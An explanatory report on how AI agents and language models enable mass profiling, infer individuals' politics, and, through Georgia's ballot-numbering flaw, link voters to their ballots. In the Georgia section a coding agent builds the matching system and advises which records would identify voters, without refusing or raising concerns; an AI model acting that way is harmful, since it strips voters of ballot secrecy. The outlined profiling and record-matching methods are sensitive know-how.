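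*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka and colleagues, 1 December 2026) is the most direct test of how well this works on private people. The team, from ETH Zurich and the research organisations Cedar Research and METR, built an agent that uses only sources anyone can query online. They obtained the consent of everyone they investigated and did not release the agent. Two press reports from 2026 give many of the detailed results. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* is from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, and Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* is from a Russian security site.

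The study's two experiments had different costs. In one, the agent competed with three professional private investigators to answer 88 set questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI. They averaged about four hours and $284 per investigation and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16, about an eighteenth of the price. With an average budget of $70, it got 78%. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

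Seven people is a small sample, and the test suited the agent because all the work was online. Investigators normally also interview neighbours, visit addresses and make phone calls. Nearly all of the $284 was pay, so the cost ratio depends heavily on local wages. An investigator who worked equally well for a quarter of the money would cost about four and a half times as much as the agent. The investigators were also allowed to use AI but still did not match the agent's best score, so better tools alone don't explain the result.

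In the other experiment, the agent had no set questions and wrote whole dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read their entire dossier and answered a questionnaire rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. They estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce the same file, and about 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At the investigators' hourly rate, 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the agent. This ratio is less reliable than the 18-fold one because it depends on time estimates from volunteers with no particular experience of detective work.

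### What the volunteers found in their files

The median participant counted 11 surprising findings. According to Antipov, about 80% came across at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find, though 爱范儿 describes these findings as shocking rather than hard to find. Some 27% (about 24 people) thought the information could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

The agent uncovered an affair that one participant had thought was well hidden, by working out the dates of the person's relationships with a former and a current partner, which overlapped. It found another volunteer's home address, which that person was sure had never appeared online and believed the agent had deduced. Other files revealed pseudonymous social media accounts, a relative in a psychiatric institution, and a father's disappearance years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about.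 In several of these cases, the agent also revealed private information about someone who had not volunteered.

The agent also used traces that few people would think of as personal information. For example, it inferred time zones from Git commits, the timestamped records programmers create when they change code. Antipov reports that it also used paid services that search data from old leaks. Anyone can buy access to these services, but the people whose data leaked never chose to make it public.

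About 97% of participants found at least one mistake in their dossier. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. These figures are consistent, because a file with 120 statements and a 3% error rate has about a 97% chance of containing at least one false statement. In one case, a family had made a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent mistook the cat for the volunteer's sister. In another, the agent wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their professional achievements, which the participant said could ruin a career. Participants thought that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause significant harm.

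A reader who didn't know the person couldn't easily spot these mistakes among thousands of words of accurate detail. The volunteers could spot them, which makes this evidence better than the studies of Reddit users whose true traits nobody knew. But the volunteers could still miss errors about their relatives or about events they had forgotten.

### Who volunteers, and how much they have online

The people in these studies agreed to be profiled, so they differ from the general public. Someone who is hiding from a violent former partner, or has a secret that could get them fired, has good reason to refuse. Their absence probably makes serious harm look rarer than it would be if someone profiled people without their consent.

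Other differences make the agent look better than it would be on the average person. It used volunteers' Git commits, so at least some of them had published code, and programmers tend to leave a lot of traces online. The Hacker News users in the deanonymisation study were similar. An agent would find much less about someone with no public accounts and a common name, and nobody has shown that it could write 12,800 accurate words about such a person.

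It's also unclear how the roughly 50 volunteers who did not complete the evaluation would have rated their dossiers. The published ratings overstate how surprising the dossiers were if these volunteers stopped because the files were dull, and understate the harm if they stopped because the files upset them.

Staying off social media only partly protects a person. Some of the surprising findings came from what relatives and acquaintances had posted. An American who never posts may still appear in a voter file, property records and court files, and almost certainly appears in commercial databases.

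### The demonstrations to Congress

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) reports that one leading supplier to government collected more than 17 billion location signals a day from roughly a billion smartphones. The US Federal Trade Commission found that this data could easily identify individuals. Even without names, the records can identify people because very few share both a home and a workplace. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records.

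American agencies including the FBI and the tax authority have bought location data without a warrant, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A California county used such data, which was precise enough to show who had entered which building on a church's property, to count how many people attended services there. None of this involved language models, and it was limited by the labour of turning billions of records into conclusions about particular people.

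In 2026, demonstrations of AI searching commercial databases for information about Americans alarmed both Democrats and Republicans in Congress, according to a summary of a 1 September Politico report that JamesWNeal (2026) posted on the social network Mastodon. In the demonstrations, AI took seconds to find details such as whether someone owns a gun, goes to church or does yoga.

In August 2026, Don Bell, a lawyer at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, described a system of this kind to the news service The Center Square. It may or may not have been one that lawmakers saw. Bell and several organisations built it in two weeks from a basic AI model and a couple of data broker subscriptions. A user could type a request to find a particular person at a clinic run by Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care. Within seconds, the system returned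 the person's name, date of birth, home, workplace, children and financial information. It could also map everyone who had travelled to the clinic and show how long each stayed.

Bell was campaigning for limits on government purchases of data, and gave no figure for how often the profiles were right. A phone's location also doesn't show why its owner was there, so a map of visitors to a clinic would include receptionists, electricians and people who had driven a friend, as well as patients. The demonstration therefore shows that someone with little skill can quickly get a list of names, but not how many of those names belong on it.

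A search can also begin with a face. Clearview, a facial recognition company, has been testing a tool that uses a face match to look for the person's possible employers, addresses, associates and social media accounts, as Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. A stranger who photographs Nora in the street would not need to know her name to search for her. If the face match is wrong, though, the tool will collect accurate facts about a different woman.

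### What the lower cost changes

The table compares the costs in the two studies. The figure for a person compiling a whole dossier is the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours multiplied by the investigators' hourly rate.

| Task, for one person | Human investigator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the owner of an online account (Lermen and colleagues) | Possibly hours of work | $1–4 |
| Answer 55% of set questions (Paleka and colleagues) | $284 | $16 |
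| Answer 78% of set questions (Paleka and colleagues) | Not reached | $70 |
| Write a whole dossier (Paleka and colleagues) | About $2,200 | About $100 |

The saving matters most to someone who wants files on many people. Suppose a government wants dossiers on 5,000 journalists and activists. At 30 hours each, the work would take 75 investigators a year and cost about $11 million. The agent would cost about $500,000, and the government would not need to find 75 people willing to do the work and keep quiet about it. Dossiers on all 217 million voters in L2's national file would still cost almost $22 billion at $100 each, far more than any election campaign can spend, and even the $16 version would cost about $3.5 billion. At current prices, an organisation would have to choose its targets, perhaps with a cheaper method such as searching a commercial database.

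The price of personal data was never much of an obstacle for someone obsessed with a single victim. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband. A separate attack the same night badly wounded a state senator and his wife. Biometric Update's *There's a national reckoning in the US on data brokers* reports that investigators found the suspect had used data brokers and people-search websites to compile detailed dossiers. The case shows that existing commercial services were already enough for such preparation, though AI could make it quicker and feasible for less patient people.

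The same abilities have good uses. A journalist may need to establish who is behind a shell company, or whether an anonymous account belongs to an official. A bank has to check that a loan applicant is real and isn't using a stolen identity, and a lawyer may be looking for the heirs of someone who died without a will. These people often need an answer to one question, such as whether two records refer to the same person, and don't need details of anyone's love life. Mistakes can also do harm, since a reporter who publishes a false accusation can face a libel suit, and a bank that trusts a mistaken file turns away an honest customer. Careful users therefore have to pay someone to check the agent's findings, so they save less than the prices in the table suggest, while someone who only wants to frighten or embarrass people can skip the checking.

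## How well can a model tell how a particular person votes?

A person's politics can mean at least four things: party registration, political leaning (which party the person feels closer to), turnout in a particular election, and the vote itself. American voter files often show registration and turnout, but anyone who wants to know a person's leaning or vote usually has to infer it.

These facts may not match. Nora may have registered as a Democrat years ago to vote in one primary, but feel closer to the Republicans now. In 2024 she may have left the presidential line on her ballot blank because she disliked both candidates. The voter file would still list her as a registered Democrat who voted in 2024.

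Most studies test whether a model can infer a person's political leaning or the vote they reported in a survey. Ballots are secret, so researchers can't check a model's guesses against actual votes unless someone matches published ballot records to names. Some people misremember or lie about their vote in surveys.

A group's result is also much easier to predict than one person's vote. If 600 of 1,000 people with identical records vote for party A and 400 for party B, a model that gives each of them a 60% chance of voting for A gets the group's result exactly right. But if it has to predict each person's vote, it does best by predicting A for everyone, and it will be wrong about 400 of them.

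### How campaigns score voters

American campaigns were scoring individual voters long before language models existed. A campaign typically starts with the state's voter file and adds consumer data, such as home ownership and estimated income. It asks a few thousand people on the list whom they support, then fits a statistical model to predict their answers from their records. The campaign uses the model to give everyone else on the list a support score, often from 0 to 100. If the model works well, about 70 in 100 people with a score of 70 support the candidate.

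A second model produces a turnout score, based mainly on which past elections the person voted in. Campaigns can check this score directly, because the next edition of the voter file shows who voted. They can check support scores only against what other people tell surveyors or against precinct-wide results.

The campaign uses the two scores together to decide how to treat someone. A likely supporter who often stays at home gets reminders to vote, and a regular voter with a middling support score gets messages meant to persuade them. The campaign may ignore a firm opponent. A mistake usually does little harm beyond wasting a leaflet. Cambridge Analytica's partisanship scores were of this general kind.

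Where voters register by party, that single entry is hard to improve on. Suppose that 92% of registered Democrats who vote choose the Democrat. A language model reads one of Nora's posts and labels her a Republican, and such labels are right 62% of the time for either party. The odds that she votes for the Democrat are then:

92/8 × 38/62 ≈ 7 : 1

That is still a chance of about 88%. If an unaffiliated voter's estimated chance of voting Republican was 50%, the same post would raise the estimate to 62%. Inference from text is therefore most useful where records contain the least information about a person's party. Some states have no party registration, though many of these record which party's primary a person voted in. Most other countries publish neither kind of record. A language model is also useful to someone who can't afford to survey several thousand people.

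### What ordinary posts reveal

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether models can tell Republicans from Democrats by their online writing, including writing that isn't about politics. One dataset contained 22,265 arguments from Debate.org, a debating site, written by 3,511 users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, in nearly equal numbers. The site sorted its debates into 23 categories, and the researchers treated everything outside "Politics" as non-political.

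The other set covered about 2,000 Reddit users, half from a conservative forum and half from a Democratic one. These users had not declared a party, so the researchers labeled them by forum and chose only those whose comments there received more upvotes than downvotes on average, assuming that members of each forum upvote their own side. To test this, five of the researchers read 50 such comments, shuffled together, and guessed the writers' parties. They were right 85% of the time individually and 92% by majority vote, so the labels are good but probably not perfect.

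For each Reddit user, the team collected up to 100 recent comments from anywhere on the site except the two partisan forums. They combined each user's comments from the same forum into a single text. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then labelled each text "Republican" or "Democratic" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

A single text was weak evidence of how a person votes. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.62 on Debate.org and 0.53 on Reddit. Guessing would score about 0.5. In a balanced two-way test like this one, F1 is usually close to the share of right answers, so GPT-4o was right about 65 times in 100 on Debate.org and 62 times in 100 on Reddit.

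Combining the model's guesses from several of a person's texts worked better than guessing from a single text. The most successful method kept only the texts on which the model was most confident for each person and took the majority guess. Using only non-political texts, GPT-4o scored 0.80 per person on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org. With political texts, it scored 0.83 and 0.75. The average Reddit user had about 21 non-political texts, of which this method used only two or three.

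The 0.80 overstates how well GPT-4o does on non-political texts, because many of the texts counted as non-political were fairly political. GPT-4o had sorted the Reddit forums by their descriptions, and it put one called MarchAgainstNazis under "Society" and one for climate sceptics under "Science". In a stricter test on half of the users, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to remove texts that looked political, and GPT-4o's score fell to 0.72. The classifier was not very accurate on Reddit, so some political text probably remained. Someone who writes only about a non-political topic, such as gardening, would be harder to classify than either score suggests.

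How well the models could infer a person's party depended heavily on the subject being discussed. On Debate.org, predictions scored 0.75 from arguments about politics, 0.74 from religion, 0.70 from science and 0.69 from health. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed much less. The revealing subjects were largely the same for both models and on both sites. Most of them have vocabulary similar to that of politics, or attract people who also discuss politics.

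Individual words showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o was more confident when a text about cars mentioned Tesla or a text about music mentioned Taylor Swift. Democrats on Reddit mentioned Swift much more often than Republicans did, but both parties used some of the most informative words about equally, such as "abortion" in health debates. The model must have used what people said about abortion, since the word alone would not have separated them.

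These results all come from people who had picked a side and made it visible. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their users were unusually willing to signal their politics, and the models could not answer "neither" in the test. If a third of the accounts on another site belonged to people who lean towards neither party, a model that labels about 80% of the partisans correctly would be right about only about 53% of all users, because it would mislabel everyone who leans towards neither.

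A snooper who starts from a name must also find the right account. If that link is right 90% of the time, and a stranger's account points to the right party half the time, the overall accuracy is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

However, both models date from 2024 and are far behind the best current ones. Newer models would probably do better, but perhaps not by much with the same simple method, since GPT-5 did only slightly better than GPT-4 on SynthPAI.

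### Combining many posts

In theory, weak clues should add up quickly. Suppose a model labels 25 texts by one person, each label has a 62% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 13 of the labels are, and the chance of that is:

Σ (from k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.62^k × 0.38^(25−k) ≈ 0.89

C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are right. Twenty-five poor guesses would thus make one fairly good guess.

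Texts by the same person are not independent, however. A Democrat who hunts, drives a pickup truck and listens to country music may look like a Republican in three different forums because the same habits show up in each. A model may also tend to answer "Democratic" when a text contains no political clue. It will then usually get a Republican's bland texts wrong, and reading more of them won't correct the error.

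Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem. If the correlation between any two labels is ρ, then n labels are worth only about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a modest correlation of 0.1, 25 texts are equivalent to about seven independent ones. A majority of seven independent labels is right about 75% of the time, well short of the 89% for 25 independent labels. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even thousands of texts would count as no more than ten independent ones, and accuracy would level off at about 78%.

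The Reddit results fit this explanation. After the stricter filter, GPT-4o scored 0.58 on single texts. A majority vote over 21 independent texts of that quality would be right about 77% of the time, or about 73% if the filter had left only 15, but the actual majority vote scored 0.61. Most of the improvement to 0.72 came from giving more weight to the texts on which GPT-4o was confident, since one comment about a tax may reveal more about how someone votes than twenty comments about football.

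### Acting only on the confident guesses

A model's overall accuracy averages easy and hard cases, but many people who use its guesses can ignore the hard ones. Suppose a model labels 10,000 people. It is very confident about 2,000 of them and gets 95% of those right, and it gets 70% of the other 8,000 right, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Someone who acts only on the confident labels has 1,900 people correctly labelled and makes 100 mistakes, compared with 2,500 mistakes for someone who acts on every label.

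Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. A campaign that wants to win a state needs to reach a large share of its voters, including those whose votes are hard to predict. A person who wants to frighten opponents can target only the 2,000, so the average accuracy in a research paper understates how reliable the method is for that purpose. The 100 people wrongly chosen would have no obvious way to find out why they were on the list.

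This works only if the model is more accurate when it is more confident. GPT-4o was in Lee and colleagues' tests, with an F1 of about 0.5 on the texts it was least confident about and above 0.8 on those it was most confident about. AutoProfiler's confidence scores were of little use for judging its accuracy. Without correct answers to compare with, a snooper cannot easily tell whether a model's confidence scores are reliable.

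The model's confident predictions also probably include many people who have more or less stated their party. A patient reader could learn almost as much about these people, but the model makes it easy to list thousands of them.

### Simulated voters

A separate line of research starts from survey answers. Much of it began with *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers turned each participant's answers to a large American election survey into a short first-person description that included race, sex, age, party, ideology, church attendance and a few other facts. GPT-3 then completed a sentence that began "In 2016, I voted for", or the same for 2012 or 2020. The table shows the percentage of people for whom its choice between the two main candidates matched their reported vote.

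| Voters | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Independents who lean to a party | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Weak partisans | 74 | 74 | 82 |
| Pure independents | 59 | 62 | 53 |
| Everyone | 85 | 87 | 89 |

These figures are high for such an old model, but the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, and it is easy to predict that a strong Republican voted for Trump. When Argyle and colleagues removed facts from the descriptions, party was the most useful single fact, although GPT-3 did better with several facts together. For pure independents in 2020, its answers were almost unrelated to the votes people reported.

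The same study shows that a model's accuracy on a group's overall result is a poor guide to its accuracy on individual votes. GPT-3 matched the most individuals' votes in 2020, an election held after its training text ended. But its estimate of the group's result was worst that year. It gave Trump 47% of the group's two-party vote, while 41% reported voting for him. In 2012, when it matched the fewest individuals, its estimate for the group was off by only about one percentage point.

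A recent Czech study found the reverse, a good result for the country without evidence of good results for individuals. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, gave OpenAI models ten facts about each of 3,880 survey participants. The facts included age, education, district, income and interest in politics, but no party and no opinions on issues. For each person, the model gave a probability of voting at all and a probability for each party. The researchers multiplied the two and added up the results:

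party's share = Σ P(voted) × P(party | voted), divided by the same sum over all parties

On average, the best models came within about 2.5 percentage points of each party's share of the vote in the 2021 parliamentary election, roughly as close as a late opinion poll. But they had been trained on text written after the election. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the result directly, its average error was 0.5 points, so it could almost reproduce the result without the voter profiles. The profiles still added information, because the predictions for individuals correctly showed which parties draw on similar voters. Neruda and colleagues do not claim to predict individuals, and they cite benchmarks in which language models get only 30–40% of individual survey answers right.

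Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch have applied a related method to real social media accounts. A language model reads an account's posts and fills in a survey on its owner's behalf. A statistical model then corrects for the differences between the site's users and the electorate to produce a poll of a state or country. Errors about individual accounts can cancel out in the poll, so even an accurate poll can't show how often the language model was right about individual people.

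Models may also contain political associations that they don't express in their answers. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) looked for these in the internal activity of seven openly available models. They gave each model statements of the parties' positions and trained a simple classifier to recognise each party from the resulting activity, which let them find components that push the model towards naming that party. They then gave the model descriptions of imaginary voters, measured how strongly these components responded, and averaged the results over large numbers of voters.

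Across six national elections, these internal measurements were often closer to real survey data than the models' own answers were. The gains were largest for traits such as age and education, particularly in the United States and Britain, but in some cases the ordinary answers were better. The method estimates how groups vote, and it requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to outsiders. Still, the results suggest that even when a model gives a vague answer about someone's politics, a skilled user may be able to extract more information from it.

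### When the party is known: the European Parliament

Politicians should be easier to predict than ordinary voters, since their party is public and usually has a position. Their votes are also often public, so researchers can check the predictions. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tested models on 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. They gave each model the member's name, age, country, national party and European group, plus speeches about the proposal with names and parties removed. Their best model was a version of Llama 3 whose training data ended before the votes.

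The model reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, an average of its F1 scores on "for", "against" and "abstain" votes, weighted by how common each is. Always predicting "for" would have scored 0.666, since about 77% of the votes were in favour. The model almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on the groups at the far left and far right.

The model's success came mostly from knowing who the members were. In one test, replacing the speeches with versions that argued the opposite lowered the score only from 0.772 to 0.753. National party was the strongest predictor, as political scientists have also found. Members who defied their group were harder to predict, and they are often the ones a lobbyist most wants to identify in advance.

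### Voters who are hard to predict

Accuracy drops in countries with many parties. *Vox populi, vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2025) repeated the American experiment with 1,905 participants in a survey after Germany's 2017 election. GPT-3.5 received detailed descriptions, including each person's party identification, left-right position, and views on immigration and inequality, but it named the person's reported choice only 46% of the time. A standard statistical model given the same facts did better, with an F1 score of 0.62, although it had the advantage of being trained on the survey itself.

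Part of the reason is that there are more wrong answers to choose from. Another is that party loyalty explains less of how people vote. Only about half of those who voted for the liberal FDP, the far-right AfD or a small party identified with the party they chose. GPT-3.5 relied heavily on party identification and was less accurate without it. Its F1 score was about 0.6 for voters of the Christian Democrats, but only about 0.3 for those of the FDP and the AfD. It also failed to use some clues that matter in Germany. Its predictions reflected that people who want less immigration are less likely to vote Green, but not that they are more likely to vote for the AfD.

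GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-3.5, also made errors on the same survey. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning from Convenience Samples* that it named the parties at the political extremes too often and hardly ever predicted that someone had not voted, whereas GPT-3.5 had predicted too many non-voters and too few AfD voters. Correcting GPT-4o's predictions for GPT-3.5's bias would therefore have made them worse.

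Further training on part of the survey improved the predictions of small open models, which then matched ordinary statistical classifiers when the missing votes were a random selection. When trained only on students, who made up 8% of the participants, the models often predicted everyone else's votes better than the classifiers did. This matters for privacy because a snooper is more likely to have data on one convenient group than on a random sample of the country. But training on only 43 unemployed people brought no improvement.

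Voters who change their minds are harder to predict. Neruda and colleagues cite a survey that followed the same Czech voters through the 2021 campaign. It found that in the last phase of the campaign, about 370,000 people switched from one opposition alliance to another that seemed more likely to beat the government. Their age, education and district stayed the same, so a profile built only from such facts could not show who had switched. Recent posts might reveal a switch by people who write about politics, but many voters never do.

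A model is thus most reliable about committed partisans and least reliable about independents, weak partisans and people who switch parties. Campaigns already know roughly how the partisans will vote, and want to identify the others because they can decide a close election. The inference is therefore much more useful for listing a party's loyal supporters than for finding people whose votes might be changed.

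## Can public records reveal how someone actually voted?

Someone's posts or party registration can only indicate how they probably voted, but published election records can sometimes show it with certainty. If only one voter could have cast a particular anonymous ballot, anyone who compares the records can tell how that person voted, even if they are an independent who never mentions politics online.

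Suppose four people from a small Georgia precinct vote early on the same Wednesday in a primary. The early voting list gives their names and shows which party's ballot each took. Someone has also worked out which anonymous ballot records come from that precinct and day.

| Party ballot | Names on the early voting list | Choices for governor in the ballot records |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Ruth | Adams |
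| Republican | Carl, Ines, Tom | Baker, Baker, Cole |

Ruth was the only Democrat, so the only Democratic ballot must be hers. It shows how she voted for governor and every other office. The match doesn't depend on how Democrats like Ruth usually vote, and it is right unless the records contain a mistake, such as a clerk entering her under the wrong precinct.

The three Republicans are better protected, since others can say only that each had a two-in-three chance of choosing Baker. But if all three had chosen Baker, everyone would know how they voted for governor, even without knowing whose ballot was whose. And if Ines is the one who chose Cole, she knows that Carl and Tom both chose Baker.

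Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2025), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, introduced the term vote revelation for such cases. They call it public when anyone can work out the vote, as with Ruth, and local when it takes private knowledge like Ines's. They also give a formula for the average number of voters publicly revealed in a group of N people:

E[R] = N × Σ wₕᴺ

Here wₕ is the chance that a random member of the group supports candidate h, and the sum covers all candidates. In a two-candidate race where 70% support the favourite, a group of ten has an average of 0.28 voters whose choice is revealed, and a group of 30 has fewer than 0.001. If 95% support the favourite, a group of 30 has an average of 6.4, because there is a 21% chance that all 30 vote the same way. Votes are therefore most exposed in very small or very one-sided groups.

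### What ballot records revealed in Maricopa County

Kuriwaki and colleagues measured how often public records reveal people's votes in Maricopa County, Arizona, where about 2.1 million people voted in the 2020 general election. The county's cast vote records show each ballot's precinct, voting method and ballot style (the set of contests printed on it). Officials' lists of who voted contain the same three facts about each person. For every combination of the three, the researchers checked whether all the ballots agreed in any of roughly 60 contests.

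| What the county publishes | Voters with at least one vote revealed to everyone | Share of all voters | Further voters whose vote one dissenting neighbour could work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals for each precinct | 19 | 0.0009% | 56 |
| Totals for each precinct and voting method | 1,088 | 0.05% | 1,225 |
| Every ballot | 3,492 | 0.17% | 2,798 |

Publishing every ballot would have kept every vote secret for 99.83% of voters, compared with 99.95% under the county's existing practice of publishing totals by precinct and voting method. The 3,492 include anyone with even one exposed vote, so many of them would have kept the rest of their ballot secret.

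Of these voters, 86% cast one of two rare kinds of ballot. One was the provisional ballot, which officials give, for example, to people whose names aren't in the precinct's poll book. The other was the federal-only ballot, which Arizona gives to people who haven't shown the proof of citizenship required for state elections. More than a quarter of provisional voters had a vote revealed. Among people who used neither kind, 496 out of 2.08 million did, or about 1 in 4,200. The county could prevent most of the exposure by reporting provisional ballots as ordinary in-person ones and combining federal-only ballots from different precincts.

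Most of the revealed votes for Trump and Biden also matched the local majority, so neighbours might have guessed them anyway. That was not true of the 31 revealed votes for the Libertarian presidential candidate, whose supporters did not live close together.

The study assumes the snooper has a complete list of voters. Maricopa's public voter file omits about 4,000 people, typically victims of stalking or domestic abuse, and doesn't distinguish provisional voters from other in-person voters. Someone with only that file would uncover fewer votes, although the researchers say anyone can request a fuller list from the county. The study also found that voters in the county's 2022 primary were two to five times as likely as general-election voters to have a vote revealed, because fewer people vote in primaries and the groups are smaller.

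A more important assumption is that nobody knows when each ballot was cast. Kuriwaki and colleagues deliberately left out times and voting order, reasoning that officials can deal with these separately from how they report results. They noted that at least one voting system had disclosed the order by accident. If an outsider can recover the order, they can divide each group by day or even by minute, and the 99.83% figure no longer applies.

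### Georgia's primary ballots

Dominion Voting Systems, since renamed Liberty Vote, made the system that had disclosed the order. Its scanners give each ballot's electronic record a number that is supposed to hide the order in which people voted. In *DVSorder*, Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues showed that these numbers only look random, because the scanners produce them by a fixed procedure that an outsider can reverse to put the records back in order. The flaw doesn't let anyone change a vote.

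J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, one of the people who discovered the flaw, described its disclosure in a letter to San Francisco's elections commission (*Halderman Email to Commission*, 2023). San Francisco's published ballot data also had the flaw. Halderman wrote that the team told Dominion in August 2022 and officials in the affected states in early October. The team then published a warning that month.

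Georgia was still using the flawed software in its primary on 19 May 2026. Max Springer, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton who had never worked in security or visited Georgia, tested whether AI could exploit it and described the result in the Center for Information Technology Policy's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026). He paid $20 for access to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs until they work. He gave it the paper about the flaw and asked whether the method would work in Georgia. Within a couple of hours he had a working system, and the agent had told him which other records it would need to identify voters, without ever refusing or raising concerns.

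Springer gave the agent each county's early voting list and cast vote records, both of which are public. The agent recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots, which were 98.9% of the in-person ballots in 114 of the 139 counties he examined. The ordered ballots still have no names on them, so this figure, the one most often quoted, is not the number of people whose votes he learned.

The order did let the agent work out the day each ballot was cast, and so sort early voters and ballots into small groups. In about 1% of cases, including Ruth's, only one early voter matched a ballot. Even if all 1.52 million ballots had come from early voters, that would be only about 15,000 people, and many Georgians vote on election day.

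Georgia's 1% is still roughly eight times the rate in Maricopa's 2020 election, where about 0.13% of in-person voters were alone in their group. The Georgia election was a primary, which probably explains part of the difference, and the recovered dates may explain much of the rest. Springer's 1% also leaves out groups whose members all voted the same way, so the two files must have revealed more votes than that.

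To separate voters within a group, Springer also obtained the scanners' audit logs and the voters' check-in records for two places, which showed when people had arrived and in what order. In Heard County, one of the state's smallest, the agent matched most of the 650 early in-person voters to a specific ballot, and the others "to within a single swap", meaning that two voters' ballots might be switched, for example because one checked in first but took longer to vote. He reports the same result for all 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, a busy voting centre in Cherokee County.

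AJC's *Georgia passed on election upgrades* (2026), a report in Atlanta's main newspaper, says Springer identified more than 2,200 voters in the two counties "with fair certainty". If all of them were among the 2,510 early voters at these sites, that is about 88%. Springer argues that he could do the same in any affected county. This is plausible wherever the logs are available and accurate, but he has shown it in only two places. Gabriel Sterling, an official in the Georgia secretary of state's office, replied that matching a voter to a ballot still involved a fair amount of guessing. This is a reasonable objection to matches that depend on arrival order, but it doesn't apply when only one person could have cast the ballot.

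Few voters have publicly confirmed a match. One is Alexander Glover, a law student at the University of Georgia, who gave a stranger written consent to look for his primary ballot. *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures* (Glover, 2026) reports that the stranger correctly named every candidate Glover had chosen. A single volunteer can't establish an error rate, but guessing a whole ballot correctly would be very unlikely if it had many contested races.

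The AI agent turned the paper into working code, which Springer estimates would have taken a programmer weeks or months. It didn't discover the flaw, which state officials had mostly dismissed as too convoluted to exploit. Jeanne Dufort, a county Democratic chair with no technical training, says she also used AI to match voters in one rural county to their primary ballots in a few hours. When AJC reported on the case in August, there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. But someone who did so quietly might leave no trace, because requesting public records is legal and the matching happens on the requester's own computer.

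### How Georgia responded

Georgia bought its voting system in 2019 and has never updated the software statewide. Officials estimated that sending technicians to update tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners would cost $15 million. In 2023 they said an update wasn't practical before the 2024 presidential election and approved only tests in several counties. The legislature didn't pay for a statewide update in 2025 or 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the secretary of state's office didn't request the money in 2026, but the office's spokesman says it had been asking for help for three years.

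In July 2026 the office told counties to stop releasing some of the data that Springer had used. Sterling said this should make matching impossible. Salleigh Grubbs, a Republican member of the State Election Board, wanted the board to force the office to install the update before November. The office's lawyer replied that there was no time, because staff were already preparing the ballots.

On 28 September, Georgia's election board voted 3–2 to let its executive director, James Mills, seek federal help in the dispute. Weeks before the election, Mills sent letters asking the Trump administration to order major changes to the voting equipment. *Georgia election board director allegedly goes rogue* (Huseman, 2026) reports that the board's chair, John Fervier, said members had neither approved nor seen the letters.

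On 1 October the board held an emergency meeting about a different remedy. *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan* (Thanawala, 2026) reports that the Republican National Committee and the state party wanted poll workers to collect the paper ballots and shuffle them before scanning. The scanning order would then no longer match the order in which people arrived. Two of the board's Republicans criticised the plan. One, Janelle King, objected that counties would have to retrain all their workers and that a ballot might fall out during the shuffling. The proposal did not win support, according to *Unusual proposal requiring Georgia election workers to ‘shuffle’ ballots at the polls* (Homan, 2026). Shuffling would have protected voters like Carl and Tom from someone with the check-in records, but not Ruth, whose ballot would still have been the only Democratic one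 from her precinct that day.

The remaining option was to redact the record numbers, which Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, had told counties to remove from any ballot data they release. Without the numbers, an outsider can't use the flaw to recover the order, so Ruth's ballot would be mixed with those of all the Democrats in her precinct who voted early at any point in the election. Ben Adida, founder of the election technology nonprofit VotingWorks, told the board that this substantially addressed the flaw, according to Bot Mutiny's *Georgia Election Board Meets on AI Ballot Secrecy Flaw* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting. Grubbs argued that the redaction broke state law, which makes ballot records public.

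Redaction can't protect voters whose records others have already obtained, including those whose May ballots Springer analysed. It also depends on every Georgia county doing it correctly. The Coalition for Good Governance, a group that campaigns for ballot secrecy, calls Raffensperger's instructions non-binding guidance.

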